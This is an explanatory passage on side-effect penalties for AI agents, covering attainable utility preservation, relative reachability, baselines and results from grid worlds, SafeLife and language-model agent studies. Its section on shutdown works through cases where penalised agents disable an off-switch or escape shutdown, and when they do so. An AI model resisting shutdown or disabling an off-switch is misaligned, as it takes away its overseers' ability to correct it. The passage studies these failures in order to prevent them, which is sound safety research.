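Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states. In attainable utility preservation, or AUP, Turner and colleagues replace these with a small set of auxiliary reward functions. For each function i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward is

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

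The denominator keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The agent can learn the Q-values by ordinary Q-learning alongside its task.

The auxiliary functions don't have to resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues drew a random reward between 0 and 1 for each state. They argue that damage such as breaking expensive equipment reduces the attainable value of so many goals that it will usually reduce it for random ones too. In an environment where the agent could wedge a crate into a corner, five random functions were enough to keep it from doing so.

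AUP gives small penalties for changes the agent can quickly reverse. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves that if an agent can be certain of getting from either of two states to the other within k steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best returns from the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound is 1 for k = 1, about 10 for k = 10 and about 63 for k = 100. If the agent cannot get back, the difference can be as large as 100.

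The 2019 paper tested AUP on five grid environments. The full version, which uses stepwise comparison and nine-step rollouts, produced the best outcome in all five. The table lists the agents that failed.

| Environment | Behaviour to avoid | Agents that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Ordinary Q-learning |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Ordinary Q-learning |
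| Correction | Disabling an off-switch | Ordinary Q-learning; relative reachability; AUP without rollouts, with the starting-state baseline, or counting only losses |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt | Relative reachability; AUP with the inaction baseline |
| Interference | Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | AUP with the starting-state baseline |

The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses of reachability. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also have passed all five tests if it had used AUP's design choices, so the results are stronger evidence for those choices than for using auxiliary rewards instead of reachability.

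AUP can also penalise finishing the task. In most of these environments, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and it can then collect no more auxiliary reward. This makes the penalty's numerator equal its denominator, so reaching a goal worth 1 yields 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes.

In 2022, Turner and colleagues tested whether AUP keeps an agent useful for goals it hasn't seen. They changed the goal at step 10 and compared an AUP agent with an ordinary one on 1,000 random goals. In the crate environment, the AUP agent did better on 78 per cent of the goals. In the environment with the person, it did better on only 49 per cent, though its average score was slightly higher. They couldn't explain the difference.

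### How penalties treat shutdown

A penalty for losing options can make an agent resist shutdown, because an agent that is off has very few options. Suppose an operator is about to shut down the machine in the five-state example, so that doing nothing at H leads to S. The baseline after one step is then S, from which the agent can reach no other state. If the agent goes to W instead, it can reach all five states. A measure that counts only losses gives this escape a penalty of 0, and one that counts all changes gives it a penalty of 0.8.

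At γ = 0.9, accepting shutdown is worth 19 and escaping to W is worth 28, so the agent prefers to escape. A loss-only penalty doesn't change that preference at any weight. If the penalty counts all changes and uses the inaction baseline, escaping to W is worth 28 − 8β. But the agent can also escape to the back room, which is worth 41.5 − 6β. The penalty there is only 0.6 per step, because the agent gains access to two states and loses access to one. The agent therefore accepts shutdown only when β is above 3.75. With β = 2, it avoids shutdown by making a different irreversible move, to the back room instead of W. With the stepwise baseline, β has to be above 37.5 for the agent to accept shutdown.

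Turner and colleagues chose to count gains as well as losses because designers need to remain able to correct an agent, even though they don't mind it becoming better at achieving the right goal. In their Correction environment, the episode ends early unless the agent disables an off-switch within the first two steps. The loss-only version of AUP disables the switch, but the full version leaves it alone, so the episode ends before it reaches its goal.

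The rollouts are essential. If the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent is on, disabling the switch now gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), and waiting one step before disabling it gives γ/(1 − γ). These differ by only 1, because the Q-value is calculated as if the agent will then do whatever is best for the auxiliary goal, including disabling the switch at the last moment. With a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing, the comparison is between an agent that stays on and one that is off, and the difference is about 250 at γ = 0.996, the value used in the experiments.

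Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test. With the inaction baseline, the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, but the versions that counted all changes didn't. With the starting-state baseline, none of their agents disabled it, whereas Turner and colleagues' agent did. The penalty weight may explain this difference, since Krakovna and colleagues searched for the best weight up to 300, while Turner and colleagues fixed λ at 0.67. Turner and colleagues' agent also left the switch alone when λ was above 1.

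The result also depends on how the environment represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that it doesn't hold in another standard test, where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues.

A penalty that counts all changes makes an agent passive, but not necessarily obedient. If the machine would stay at H by default and an operator asks it to go to S, complying incurs a penalty of 0.8 under either rule. The penalty also discourages improvements that the designers would welcome.

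In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent five separate utilities so that its obedience doesn't depend on the penalty. In order of priority, they are deferring to a person, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, a version of AUP, and the task. The weights make higher-ranked utilities dominate lower ones. This version of AUP measures changes in what the agent expects given its beliefs, so it also applies when the agent can't observe the full state. Nayebi proves that an optimal agent with these utilities defers in a one-step shutdown game. For longer tasks, the probability of a safety violation stays bounded if the agent has learned the utilities accurately enough.

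### Larger environments

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder set of tests based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent gets reward for building or removing certain patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green patterns that aren't part of its reward. The paper concluded that reachability measures and AUP needed more work before they could handle such large, changing worlds. Turner and colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife the following year.

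Random rewards for billions of states would be too hard to learn. Turner and colleagues instead trained a network to compress each observation into a single number and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They compared this method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects as share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
| --- | --- | --- |
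| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

An agent with a simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting value, avoided side effects better than AUP in two of the three static tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, this agent usually earned nothing, because the world kept changing whatever it did.

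It isn't clear why AUP worked so well here. It did worse with four or eight auxiliary functions than with one, the reverse of the result in small grids. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty may have helped the agent learn the task, as a shaping reward can. They tested agents in the same environments used for training, and results varied from one set of environments to another. When they raised the final penalty weight above 0.5, the agent eventually stopped moving.

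*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a way to set the weight automatically. The method replaces the auxiliary Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, and raises the weight after each harmful outcome and lowers it after each safe one. This keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target. However, the agent has to make some harmful mistakes for the weight to adjust, so the method suits harms that people can tolerate occasionally.

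Doing nothing isn't always a safe default. Lindner and colleagues note that a driverless car that does nothing on a motorway will crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, where inaction always leads to a crash, the stepwise baseline wouldn't penalise the car for spilling coffee on its seats. A policy such as "follow the road" would be a better baseline, but someone has to write one for each kind of task.

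*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that impact measures remain limited to simple environments such as grid worlds, mainly because they require the agent to observe the state. Some recent work on language-model agents avoids this requirement by penalising a harm that the designers have named. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could grant one another favours, some of which harmed an absent team. Penalising that harm cut its rate among the risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but it also cut the share of all favours that agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, so some of the improvement came from agents helping less.

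For such agents, even gathering information can remove options. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) studies "trap reads", where reading something prevents the agent from making a change it needs later, and nothing in the episode can undo this. Recent evaluations of side effects focus on calls that change the state and count an unnecessary read as at most a wasted call. A trap read is also an arrow out of a component on the graph, but a penalty that covers only writing and deleting would miss it.

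### When every move is irreversible

Unreachability stops working if the state includes a clock, because the agent can then never return to an earlier state. With the starting state as the baseline, the penalty is 1 at every step whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. This also explains why unreachability passes the Sushi test, where the moving belt makes the starting state unreachable anyway. With the inaction baseline, the agent at W can't get to "H at this moment", so going to W gets a penalty of 1, the same as shutting down, and unreachability penalises the agent for doing anything at all.

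Relative reachability works better if the baseline has the same clock time. Suppose the five-state example runs for 100 steps, with a separate state for each place and time. Compared with staying at H, the penalty is 0.008 for a first move to W, 0.59 for one to R1 and 0.78 for one to S. These are close to the original penalties of 0, 0.6 and 0.8, because moving to W puts only a few combinations of place and time out of reach. However, the penalty for shutdown falls during the run, because fewer later states remain to be lost. Entering S at step 90 adds a penalty of only 0.08.

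Relative reachability also fails when the state records the whole history. In the three-move version of the example, 9 of the 20 state sequences begin by staying at H. If staying is the default, any other first move rules out all 9, so a measure that counts only losses over complete sequences gives W, R1 and S the same penalty of 9/20. A measure that counts all changes adds the sequences that only the new move makes possible, of which there are 6 for W, 4 for R1 and 1 for S. The penalties are then 0.75, 0.65 and 0.5, so shutting down becomes the departure from the default with the smallest penalty.

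Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem in chaotic environments, where a small action eventually changes many details, such as the weather. Every action then leads far from the baseline. With a high penalty weight the agent does nothing, and with a low one it can cause serious harm, because a slightly different breeze is penalised about as much as a hurricane. The problem gets worse as agents become better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions.

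The usual remedy is to measure options in less detail. If the auxiliary goals in the five-state example depend only on where the agent is, and not on when or how it got there, the undiscounted penalties return to 0, 0.6 and 0.8. But the designer then has to decide which details matter, and a general penalty was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues add that an advanced agent may do better by changing its own representation of the world, and the designer would then no longer control how much detail the penalty uses.
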